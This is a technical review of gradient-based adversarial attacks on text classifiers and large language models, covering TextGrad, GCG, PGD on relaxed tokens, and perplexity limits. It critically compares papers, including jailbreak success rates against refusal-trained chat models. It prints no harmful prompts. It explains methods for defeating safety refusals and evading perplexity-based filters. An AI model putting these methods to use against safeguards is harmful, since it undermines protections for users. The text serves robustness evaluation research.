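
If the clipped weights are already within the budget, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise, $\mu$ is the number that makes the results add up to exactly $k$.

For example, suppose three site weights are (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) after a step and the budget is one edit. The weights add up to 2.0. Subtracting a third from each would bring the sum to 1 but make the last weight negative, and setting that weight to 0 would raise the sum to about 1.03. The right value of $\mu$ is 0.35, which gives (0.55, 0.45, −0.05) before clipping and (0.55, 0.45, 0) after it.

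A computer can find $\mu$ by repeatedly halving an interval. It starts between 0 and 0.9 and tries the midpoint, 0.45, for which the weights add up to only 0.80. So $\mu$ must be smaller, and the computer tries 0.225, which gives a sum of 1.325. After about ten rounds, it has $\mu$ to within 0.001. A similar projection makes the replacement weights at each position add up to exactly 1.

Hou and colleagues took the projection from an attack on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using the links between them. That attack chooses which links to add or remove, and each choice is also yes-or-no under a budget. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), Xu, Chen and colleagues relaxed each choice to a weight between 0 and 1, proved that the projection formula gives the nearest allowed weights, and ran PGD on the weights. They computed gradients from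 the relaxed weights and drew real graphs only after the last step, whereas TextGrad draws real texts at every step.

The projection limits the sum of the site weights, which is the average number of edits, so a single draw can exceed the budget. With a budget of one and site weights of 0.55 and 0.45, TextGrad edits both positions in about 25% of draws and neither in another 25%. With a budget of five spread evenly over ten positions, about 38% of draws exceed the limit. The problem shrinks as the weights approach 0 or 1, but the method doesn't force them to.

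Xu and colleagues deal with this by keeping only the draws within the budget. Hou and colleagues state that TextGrad may modify at most $k$ tokens, but they describe no step that rejects draws that exceed this limit. If TextGrad kept such draws, some of its texts would have more edits than the competing attacks could make.

### How well it did

Hou and colleagues used 20 steps with 20 draws each, so one run takes 400 forward and backward passes. TextGrad then draws 20 more texts and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2 among those that fool the classifier. If none does, it restarts. On SST-2, TextGrad averaged 3.7 seconds per review, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack, and 11.4 seconds for GBDA.

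All the attacks except GBDA could change up to 25% of the words. The most informative comparison is with a greedy search that uses TextGrad's candidates but ranks positions first, as TextFooler does. Against a BERT classifier on SST-2, TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of reviews with an average perplexity of 266, and the greedy search succeeded on 87.8% with a perplexity of 428. HotFlip also chooses the position and the word together, but it succeeded on only 56.1% even with TextGrad's candidates, so choosing them together isn't enough if the estimate behind the choice is poor.

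Across five datasets and three models, TextGrad had the highest success rate in 14 of 15 cases and led by at least three percentage points in 12. The exception was BERT on AG News, where TextGrad reached 74.5% and BBA, a query attack that uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which texts to try, reached 74.7% with less than half the perplexity. Hou and colleagues state that five steps are enough for TextGrad to beat the best query attack on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the AG News result.

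They also removed parts of the method. The table shows success rates against BERT. MNLI and QNLI are two more inference datasets.

| Dataset | Greedy search | TextGrad | TextGrad without restarts | TextGrad without restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.8% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| MNLI | 88.2% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| RTE | 60.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| QNLI | 68.0% | 70.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% |
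| AG News | 60.4% | 74.5% | 68.9% | 54.2% |

A single run of TextGrad without sampling real texts at each step did worse than greedy search on all five datasets, so relaxing the choices and following the gradient gave no advantage on their own. A single run with sampling beat greedy search on four of the five, and restarts added another two to six points.

The comparison with greedy search doesn't show that gradients are necessary. The greedy search fixes the order of positions before trying any replacement, and it makes only one attempt. A fairer comparison would use a search that tests all candidates at all positions before each edit. The first edit in a 20-word sentence would take about 1,000 queries, so this search could have made roughly two edits within the total of 2,000 queries that Hou and colleagues allowed the query attacks. They did not include such a search. They also didn't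 run TextGrad with positions fixed in advance, which would have shown how much it gains from choosing positions and words together.

A 5% budget allows only one edit in a 20-word review, so edits can't interact and the greedy search can fail only by picking the wrong position. With this budget, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of SST-2 reviews and the greedy search on 18.0%. With a 30% budget, the gap was smaller, with TextGrad at 95.8% and the greedy search at 90.1%. The gap would shrink like this if positions chosen in advance were often wrong, because a larger budget lets the greedy search reach the right ones eventually. But it would also shrink if some of TextGrad's draws exceeded the budget, because a second edit helps most when only one is allowed.

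TextGrad's texts were less impressive against models it had not attacked. Hou and colleagues generated texts against each of three SST-2 classifiers and tried them on the other two. By their own figures, TextGrad came first for only one of the six pairs of models, although they write that it transferred better than the other attacks in nearly all cases. In that pair, texts made against BERT fooled the RoBERTa classifier 64.9% of the time, compared with 59.7% for greedy search. For the other five pairs, BAE or greedy search did slightly better. Averaged over all six, TextGrad and BAE were about equal, at 56.6% and 56.3%.

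### What readers made of the altered reviews

Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 reviews that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully, shuffled the 200 altered versions, and asked four people to label each as positive or negative. On average, they gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE's. The difference is too small to mean much with 100 reviews per attack.

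Both figures are below 50%, the rate expected from random guessing between two labels. If the edits had only garbled the reviews, people should have matched the original label about half the time. Many of the edits must therefore have reversed the sentiment, and in those cases the classifier's new label was correct.

The BERT classifier was right on 93.1% of the untouched reviews and on 6.0% under TextGrad, a drop of 87.1 points. If only 43.5% of the successful attacks caused real errors, those errors account for about 38 points of the drop. The result would then show only that the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 55%. The true share of valid examples may differ, since the sample contained only reviews on which BAE had also succeeded, but it would have to be much higher to support the 6% figure.

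One likely cause is that TextGrad's objective doesn't compare the meaning of the new text with that of the old, whereas GBDA has a similarity term and TextFooler uses a sentence encoder. TextGrad relies on its list of candidate words, which, as with BERT-Attack, can include words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. Checking them against WordNet removes only the antonyms that WordNet lists.

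Some of the perplexity gap between 266 and 428 may come from how TextGrad selects its output, not from its fluency term. TextGrad picks the successful text with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity, and Hou and colleagues then scored all the attacks with a larger model from the GPT-2 family. If five successful draws have perplexities of 250, 300, 400, 450 and 600, their average is 400, but TextGrad reports 250. The greedy search stops at its first success, so it has only one text to report. Any attack that can produce several successful texts could lower its perplexity in the same way. Hou and colleagues did not test TextGrad without the fluency term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

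### Training on the attack

Because TextGrad gives usable results in five steps, it can generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Hou and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on SST-2 this way, then tested them with the full 20 steps and up to ten restarts. The table shows accuracy on unmodified reviews and under four attacks.

| Training | Untouched | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
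|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| PGD on embeddings | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| TextFooler examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

Running PGD on the embeddings, without converting the result into words, barely helped. Training on real altered texts helped much more, and each model did best against the attack it had trained on. The fairest test is therefore against BERT-Attack and BAE, which neither model had seen. The model trained on TextGrad did better against both, but these attacks also take their candidates from a masked language model, so they resemble TextGrad more than TextFooler does.

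However, accuracy on untouched reviews fell from 93.1% to 80.4%, so the model made almost three times as many errors on them. A variant that used TRADES, a training objective designed to balance accuracy and robustness, recovered only about one percentage point.

Invalid examples may explain part of this loss. If the attack turns a positive review into one that people would read as negative, training still teaches the model to label it positive, and this could happen for around half of the altered reviews. The same problem could inflate the gains, because the model is scored as correct for keeping its answer on altered reviews whose correct label has changed.

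Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the training with TRADES and five random seeds. Accuracy on untouched text fell from 92.4% to an average of 80.9%, so the drop was not specific to one run. The training modestly improved robustness to TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 95.2% to 71.4%, and robust accuracy rose from about 4% to about 23%. It did not protect the model against changes to a single character. These succeeded on 67.3% of inputs, compared with 64.0% after standard training, although results varied so much between seeds that the increase could be chance.

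By contrast, training on Charmer's one-character edits reduced their success rate to 20.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about five points, but it did not improve robustness to TextFooler.

### Edits it cannot make

Like GBDA, TextGrad can't insert or delete tokens, and it can't rephrase a sentence. Hou and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope to extend the relaxation to other edits.

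Some query attacks can make such edits. BAE can insert words, and CLARE, one of the attacks in TextAttack, uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge tokens. A classifier that withstands TextGrad may therefore still fail on a slightly longer or shorter version of the same sentence. Hou and colleagues suggest combining TextGrad with other attacks, as AutoAttack combines attacks for images, but did not try it.

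### Whether evaluators took it up

Search results for "TextGrad" are a misleading guide to how many researchers use the attack, because better-known software has the same name. In 2024, researchers released an unrelated library called TextGrad for improving the output of systems built on language models. *TextGrad: AutoGrad for Text*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that a language model comments on a draft, such as buggy code, and the system uses the comments to revise it. The library's "gradients" are these written comments, not derivatives.

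TextGrad seems to have had little influence on how researchers test text classifiers. *Subspace Defense* (2024) evaluates a defence with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which misspells or replaces words. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses the same three and adds GBDA, not TextGrad, as its white-box attack. *destroR* (2025), which tests Bangla models, describes TextFooler and BAE as the standard black-box baselines for word substitution. A short overview of text robustness in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) covers HotFlip, TextFooler and TextAttack but not TextGrad.

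Even other researchers who adapted PGD to text have compared their work with query attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) reports a higher success rate and fewer queries than BERT-Attack.

Convenience is probably a major reason for this. Both of the 2024 defence papers ran their query attacks from the TextAttack library, while Hou and colleagues published TextGrad as separate code. Gradient attacks are also harder to maintain, because they depend on the model's internals. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested nine word-based attacks from TextAttack but had to leave out HotFlip because it didn't work with recent BERT-based models. Query attacks also already succeed often enough to make most classifiers look fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024)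 found average success rates of 30% to 78% against widely used models. The rates were highest for TextFooler and PWWS, another synonym attack.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues are an exception. They ran TextGrad again alongside Charmer and other attacks, each at its default settings instead of under a shared limit of 25% of the words. These are the results for BERT, with similarity scored by the Universal Sentence Encoder:

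| Dataset | TextGrad success | TextFooler success | TextGrad similarity | TextFooler similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| MNLI | 93.7% | 92.3% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| RTE | 81.8% | 79.6% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| QNLI | 77.4% | 80.6% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 85.9% | 79.0% | 0.77 | 0.84 |

TextGrad's own evaluation put it more than ten points ahead of TextFooler on SST-2. In this test, TextGrad was slightly behind on SST-2 and QNLI and ahead on the other three datasets, and its output was less similar to the original text on all five. TextFooler probably gained most from the change of settings, since its success rate on SST-2 had been 82.8% under the 25% limit. TextGrad's advantage therefore depends on holding both attacks to the same budget. Evaluators have reason to impose one if they want to know how few edits it takes to fool a model, but they would see little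 difference between the attacks if they ran each as published.

Charmer succeeded on at least 97% of inputs in each of the five datasets, usually by changing only a few characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that used projected gradient steps, but it did worse than the one that used only queries.

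## Greedy coordinate gradient and projected gradient descent on large language models

TextGrad changes a few words of a given sentence until a classifier mislabels it. Since 2023, many researchers have instead studied a less constrained task on large language models, in which the attacker can fill a block of tokens freely and tries to make the model produce a particular output.

A harmless version of the task is to find 20 tokens after which a model outputs "Lisbon". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text $y$ after the input $x$:

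$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(y_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of tokens in the target. Suppose "Lisbon" takes two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first. The whole name then has a probability of 0.4, and the loss is 0.92. The attacker wants to lower this loss, whereas HotFlip was designed to raise a classifier's loss.

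Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ran this kind of search on Wikipedia passages. They put up to ten free tokens in front of a passage and tried to make a model continue it with a chosen token. Across 5,000 passages, they could produce the token that actually came next more than 97% of the time on each of three models. When they chose targets evenly from the model's most likely to least likely tokens, they succeeded only 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model. Among the targets they reached, the unlikely ones needed no more free tokens than the likely ones. Both percentages are lower bounds, as with any search of this kind.

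### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

For blocks of four or more tokens, Bhargava and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It starts from an arbitrary block and repeats four operations:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position in the block, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
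2. At each position, it shortlists the $k$ tokens that should lower the loss most according to the gradient.
3. It draws $B$ swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It computes the true loss of each of the $B$ resulting texts and keeps the text with the lowest.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million possible single swaps. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, ran GCG with $k = 256$ and $B = 512$. With these settings, each step shortlists 5,120 swaps and computes the true loss for 512 of them, or about one in 2,000 of all possible swaps. Over 250 steps, these checks alone take 128,000 forward passes.

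In its last operation, GCG moves to the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current text, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This may help the search leave a text that no single swap improves.

GCG differs from the older AutoPrompt search mainly in where it tests replacements. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of forward passes over the whole block. Zou and colleagues tested whether each attack could make Vicuna, an open chat model, output exact target strings. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings, AutoPrompt for 25%, and GBDA, which optimises blends of tokens, for none. The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt also suggests that fixing the position before comparing replacements makes an attack much less effective.

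### Why a poor gradient is good enough

GCG uses the same gradient estimate as HotFlip, which often ranks a bad swap first, but GCG needs only one good swap in its batch. Suppose that 0.05% of all possible swaps would lower the loss. A batch of 512 swaps drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would then have a 23% chance of containing at least one of them. If the gradient is used to choose a shortlist in which 0.5% of swaps would lower the loss, a batch drawn from that shortlist has a 92% chance, even though 199 of every 200 shortlisted swaps don't help.

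Drawing at random from the shortlist also loses little, because the best of 512 random draws from 5,120 swaps is, on average, about the tenth best overall.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this tolerance by replacing the gradient with a prediction. Each layer of a model produces a vector for every token, and they fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the vectors at an intermediate layer, so the attack can skip the backward pass. In GCG, they used the predicted gradient only to choose the shortlist, and still picked the swap using the true loss. They also used predicted gradients for PGD on the model's input embeddings, where the gradient sets the direction of every step and nothing corrects it. The table shows success rates on HarmBench, a set of requests that chat models should refuse.

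| Model | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Ten-step PGD on embeddings, true gradient | Ten-step PGD on embeddings, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 3.9% |

GCG did about equally well with either gradient, while PGD lost most of its success. The two results are not fully comparable, because Ciosek and colleagues fitted a separate formula for GCG, using texts from GCG runs, and that formula may have been more accurate than the one used for PGD.

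They also didn't run GCG with randomly proposed swaps. Their random baseline fills the block once, with no search, so its low success doesn't show how much the gradient contributes. Su and colleagues' experiments on search systems are more informative. In those experiments, the gain from gradient-based candidates over random ones ranged from large to negligible.

The predicted gradient let GCG process 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. That gain should shrink as the batch grows, because the forward passes for the candidates take far more compute than any other step in GCG. The formula also needs refitting for each model and type of target.

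### Luck and the starting text

Checking the true loss helps GCG avoid bad swaps, but a series of swaps that each lower the loss can still end at a poor result. Cardoso and colleagues measured this while searching for texts that activate internal features of Gemma 2 2B. For 50 mostly difficult features, they ran GCG three times from text written by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens.

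Runs from the same starting text often reached very different activations. The typical gap between the best and worst of three runs was 20% of the feature's strongest activation on a large collection of ordinary text. The choice of starting text also affected the result, with the model-written text leading to the better one in 62% of comparisons. By contrast, PGD restarts on images ended at nearly the same loss wherever they began.

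Cardoso and colleagues checked only 32 candidates per step, so chance probably affected their results more than it would have with 512. But the results suggest that an evaluator should run GCG several times before concluding that a target can't be reached. In the same study, a search that used no gradients and appended only tokens to which the language model assigned high probability beat GCG on 43.6% of 486 features.

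### Free tokens instead of an edited sentence

GCG avoids one of the three obstacles by changing the task. The attacker chooses in advance a block of 20 tokens that GCG may change, and every other token stays as it was. Within the block, GCG chooses the position and the token together. Edits there are not penalized, so GCG can replace all 20 tokens and doesn't need anything like TextGrad's site variables to decide which few to change.

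This makes the search easier, but it also changes what the attack measures. Someone who wants to know whether a sentiment classifier can withstand five changed words in a 20-word review learns little from an attack that adds 20 arbitrary tokens after the review. The Lisbon task also has no correct answer that should stay the same, so a successful attack shows that the attacker can steer the model, not that the model made an error.

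The attacker still has to decide where to put the block. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (February 2026) tested five chat models and found that neither the start nor the end of the prompt was best for all of them, and that trying only one understates the attack's success.

GCG also does nothing to keep the block fluent. Its loss contains only the probability of the target, and any token in the vocabulary may appear in the block. According to Cardoso and colleagues, the result is usually gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. A fluency term would be easy to add, because GCG makes its final choice among real texts, and a language model can measure their perplexity directly.

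### Small steps on relaxed tokens

GCG changes one token per step and runs the model hundreds of times to choose that change. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) returned to small steps, which can adjust every position at once. Each position holds a blend of tokens, as in GBDA. Their attack stores the blend's weights directly and uses no random draws, whereas GBDA stores numbers that a softmax turns into random blends.

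Each position has one weight per token in the vocabulary. The weights must not be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose only "Portugal", "capital" and "coffee" matter at one position, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gradient of the loss is (−1, 0, 2). A step of size 0.5 against the gradient gives (1.0, 0.3, −0.8), which breaks both rules. The attack then projects the weights much as TextGrad does, subtracting the same number from all three and setting negative results to 0. Here that number is 0.15, which gives new weights of (0.85, 0.15, 0).

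The projection improves on a softmax by making many weights exactly zero. In one run on a Falcon model, the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to about ten. Ten options at each of 20 positions still allow $10^{20}$ texts.

The attack then pushes each blend closer to a single token. It measures how mixed the weights $p_j$ are with the Gini index:

$$S = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

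This is the chance that two tokens drawn at random according to the weights will differ, so it is 0 when one token has all the weight. For (0.85, 0.15, 0) it is 0.255. If the target index is 0.18, the attack moves the weights directly away from an even split between the two tokens with nonzero weight until they reach (0.9, 0.1, 0). Geisler and colleagues call this step the entropy projection.

The pseudocode in their paper appears to reverse this step. As written, it leaves well-mixed weights unchanged and evens out concentrated ones, which would widen the gap between blends and real tokens.

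After both projections, the attack takes the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the true loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. GBDA, by contrast, checks real text only at the end. If the new attack finds no better text for a set number of steps, it restarts from the best one.

The attack can also change the length of the block, which GBDA and TextGrad cannot do. It gives each position $i$ another number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. Every token in a language model gathers information from other tokens in proportion to attention weights. The attack in effect multiplies the attention that token $i$ receives by $m_i$, before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. The token is absent when $m_i$ is 0 and fully present when it is 1, so gradient steps can insert or remove it gradually.

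### How fast it is

Geisler and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 prompts, using a seven-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. The first column of results shows the success rate after 60 seconds per prompt.

| Attack | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on relaxed tokens | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

A four-point difference on 100 prompts could easily be chance, so PGD and GCG were about equal at this point. The paper's main claim is that PGD matched GCG's results up to ten times faster, measured by how quickly the probability of the target rose.

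The times for PGD are averages over 25 prompts that the attack processed in parallel. Sixty seconds per prompt means the whole group ran for 25 minutes, and each prompt received about 1,700 steps. This is a fair measure for an evaluator with hundreds of prompts, but someone attacking a single prompt would not get the 28 steps per second that the average implies. GCG had time for only about 18 steps, fewer than the number of tokens in its block. Limited memory also restricted it to 256 candidates per step, half as many as Biswas and colleagues used.

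PGD also benefited from 128 trials to find good settings, run on 50 of the same 100 prompts. GBDA had at least as many trials, which makes the gap between PGD and GBDA more convincing. Geisler and colleagues don't describe tuning GCG's settings this way.

They attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation, and their measurements support this. The average loss was 0.092 without the entropy projection or variable length, 0.085 with variable length, and 0.078 with both. A loss of 0.092 corresponds to a target probability of about 91%, and 0.078 to about 92%. With standard errors of around 0.01, these differences are too small to show that either addition helped.

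Even with these additions, the attack sometimes needed many steps to find a better real text. Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective real tokens are much harder to find than effective blends of tokens.

### Pulling embeddings towards the average

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, dropped the weights and optimised the embeddings directly. To keep the embeddings from drifting far away from every real token, they added a penalty for distance from the average token embedding $\bar e$:

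$$L(e) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i} \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ of the block, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. In practice, they used a standard optimiser that shrinks the embeddings slightly at each step, which has almost the same effect because the average embedding is close to zero. After the last step, the attack replaces each embedding with the nearest real token.

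The penalty keeps embeddings in the region where most tokens are, but it doesn't bring them close to any particular one. In the earlier example with tokens at −1 and +1, the average lies halfway between them. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the penalty helps. It raised the success rate from 19.5% to 58.5% on Vicuna, but only from 33% to 40.5% on Llama 2.

The Llama 2 result suggests that something besides the penalty contributed a good deal. In Chacko and colleagues' tests, an earlier attack that also optimised free embeddings and rounded them in the same way succeeded only 6% of the time, so the new method was far ahead even without the penalty. They also added a little noise to the starting embeddings, limited the size of the gradient, varied the step size during the run and chose a starting step size for each model, but they did not test these changes separately.

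### Multiplying the weights instead of projecting them

Biswas and colleagues kept the blends of Geisler and colleagues but changed the update. Instead of subtracting the gradient from the weights, their attack multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradient, then divides by the total:

$$p_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_j \exp(-\eta g_j)}{\sum_v p_v \exp(-\eta g_v)}$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient for token $j$ and $\eta$ is the step size. With the weights and gradient from the earlier example and a step size of 0.5, the result is about (0.69, 0.25, 0.06). The weights stay positive and add up to 1 automatically. But "coffee" keeps some weight, which PGD removed, so the method needs another way to settle on single tokens. One of the terms it adds is a small penalty that grows as the largest weight at a position falls.

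Researchers call this update exponentiated gradient descent. Biswas and colleagues present it as a way to avoid projection, but they also show that dividing by the total is itself a projection under a different measure of distance. Any time saving is probably small, since projection barely slowed PGD down compared with GBDA.

They prove that the basic update converges to a point where small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss, if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. The proof doesn't cover the version in their experiments, which uses the Adam optimiser. It also applies only to blends, so it doesn't guarantee a good real text.

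### Four attacks after the same number of steps

Chacko et al. and Biswas et al. belong to the same research group and tested their methods on the same five open chat models. Each test used 50 requests from each of four collections. An attack counted as successful only if two other language models both judged the response harmful. The figures for GCG and PGD are identical in the two papers, so one table can hold all four attacks.

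| Model | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient descent | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 38% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 63% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46% | 60% | 67% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT | 43% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 52% |

Regularised relaxation performed best on every model, but Biswas and colleagues did not include this older method among their baselines. Exponentiated gradient descent beat GCG on every model, though its lead on Falcon and MPT was at most three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 requests. Under a stricter threshold for success, GCG led on MPT, 42% to 39%.

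Every attack in the comparison runs for the same number of steps (250 in the paper by Chacko and colleagues), but a step of GCG takes hundreds of times as much computation as a step of the others. This difference explains most of regularised relaxation's claimed speedup of two orders of magnitude over GCG. It also makes the two new methods' higher success rates more impressive, because they used far less computation. The table doesn't show how GCG would have compared if every attack had used the same amount of computation.

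The low figures for PGD are harder to interpret because Geisler and colleagues had not released their code, so the group wrote its own version. That version ran for 250 steps, whereas the original attack had time for about 1,700 in its 60-second test. Biswas and colleagues also report that the gap between blends and real tokens remained large despite the entropy projection. If they followed the published pseudocode exactly, the reversed step may be part of the reason.

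Like GCG, all three relaxed attacks fill a reserved block and are not optimized for fluency in these tests. Geisler and colleagues write that their loss could include a term favoring low perplexity, and that a variable length should make natural prompts easier to find, but they did not try it.

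## Limiting perplexity, and whether it measures fluency

Researchers who want readable text from attacks like GCG mostly measure each candidate's perplexity. They can either add a penalty to the loss, equal to the logarithm of the perplexity times a weight $\lambda$, or leave the loss unchanged and set a hard limit, discarding every text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Suppose that a search has found three texts, and that a lower loss is better for the attacker:

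| Text | Loss | Perplexity | Total with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total with $\lambda = 0.3$ | Total with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 20 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 150 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 8,100 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.2 |

The lightest penalty selects C, the middle one B and the heaviest A. With a perplexity limit of 200, the attack selects B. The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the scale of the loss, so two attacks with the same weight can produce texts with very different perplexities. GBDA and TextGrad both use penalties. Attacks that share a perplexity limit search the same set of allowed texts, as attacks on images do under the 8/255 limit.

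### Many weights at once

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, avoid having to choose a weight. They look for short texts that strongly activate one internal feature of a language model, such as a single neuron, to learn what the feature detects. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \log \mathrm{PPL}(t)$$

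where $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on the text $t$. EPO keeps eight texts, one for each of eight weights between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes 32 variants of each text by GCG-style swaps, then picks the best of all 256 variants for each weight. After 300 rounds, the user has a range of trade-offs, from fairly natural texts with modest activations to gibberish with high ones.

In one harmless test, the aim was to make "dog" the next token. The score was the lead of "dog" over the most likely alternative, and texts containing "dog" were not allowed. These are some of the results:

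| Text | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| A mixture of words and code fragments | 4.62 | 18,840 |

The last step multiplies the perplexity by about 90 but adds only 1.38 to the lead. An attack that gives perplexity a small fixed weight might still take that step, and the user would never see the lower-perplexity alternative.

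Thompson and colleagues found that ordinary 12-token passages have an average log perplexity of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40). They treat any log perplexity below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as normal. The "canine" text is well below that limit, though hardly anyone would write it.

Such a limit can also change which method looks best. Thompson and colleagues tried to push a model's internal activations in randomly chosen directions. With no limit, EPO's texts did better than the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When EPO's texts had to have a log perplexity below 6, the ordinary passages did slightly better.

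### What a penalty does to the search

A fluency penalty can keep the search from finding a good text. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing only one of them leaves a broken word with high perplexity, so the search may never reach the version in which both have changed. Thompson and colleagues mention this as one reason EPO gets stuck.

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a penalty might also help GCG by steering its search away from unproductive gibberish. They tried penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on the same 50 mostly difficult features they had used to study how much GCG depends on luck. Heavier penalties lowered the activations across the whole set.

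They also checked whether a penalty made the texts more informative. Three raters, one of them an author, used a five-point scale to judge how clearly the texts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature detects. GCG with a penalty weight of 1 scored about the same as GCG without a penalty. The raters judged only how clearly the pattern showed, so the penalised texts may still have been more fluent.

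Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, produced clearly better-rated texts, and it includes a fluency penalty. The penalty's weight starts near zero and rises during the search, so it has little effect on the early rounds. Users can also set a threshold below which texts aren't penalized, which makes the method a compromise between a penalty and a limit. The GCG experiment applied its penalty from the start, so it doesn't show whether introducing the penalty later helps.

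*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty during the search and a perplexity limit afterwards. It compares methods only on texts with a log perplexity between 3 and 9 (a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100). The lower bound excludes very predictable text, which often just repeats a word. Within this range, EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92.4% of features. Cardoso and colleagues, who ignored fluency when comparing activations, found GCG ahead of EPO on 63.2%. The limit explains only part of the difference between these results, because Cardoso and colleagues also let GCG optimise six texts independently.

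The range also excluded much fluent text. For the features of one model, 754 of EPO's 838 texts fell inside it, compared with 124 of GCG's 306. However, only 803 of 1,011 real passages fell inside it, and only 261 of 612 texts written by GPT-4o, presumably because many of GPT-4o's texts were too predictable.

Graham and colleagues also tried a method closer to PGD's projection. Every 15 rounds, their variant of EPO keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a random selection of the others. A language model that can fill gaps in any order then rewrites the rest. They describe this as projecting the text back onto fluent language. Unlike clipping a pixel, the rewriting step doesn't find the nearest allowed text or guarantee that the result meets any threshold. But it changes several tokens at once, so it can get past broken words that would stop a search that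 swaps one token at a time. The variant beat plain EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%.

### Why a limit needs a window

A limit on the perplexity of a whole text is easy to satisfy if the text is long. In the first section's example, replacing one token with another that was 256 times less likely raised the perplexity of a 100-token text only from 4 to 4.23. In an 8-token text, the same replacement would raise it from 4 to 8. The limit is therefore applied to a rolling window, which covers tokens 1 to 8, then 2 to 9, and so on, and the text passes only if every window does. Using windows of the same length also makes the threshold fairer, because short texts tend to have higher perplexities than long ones.

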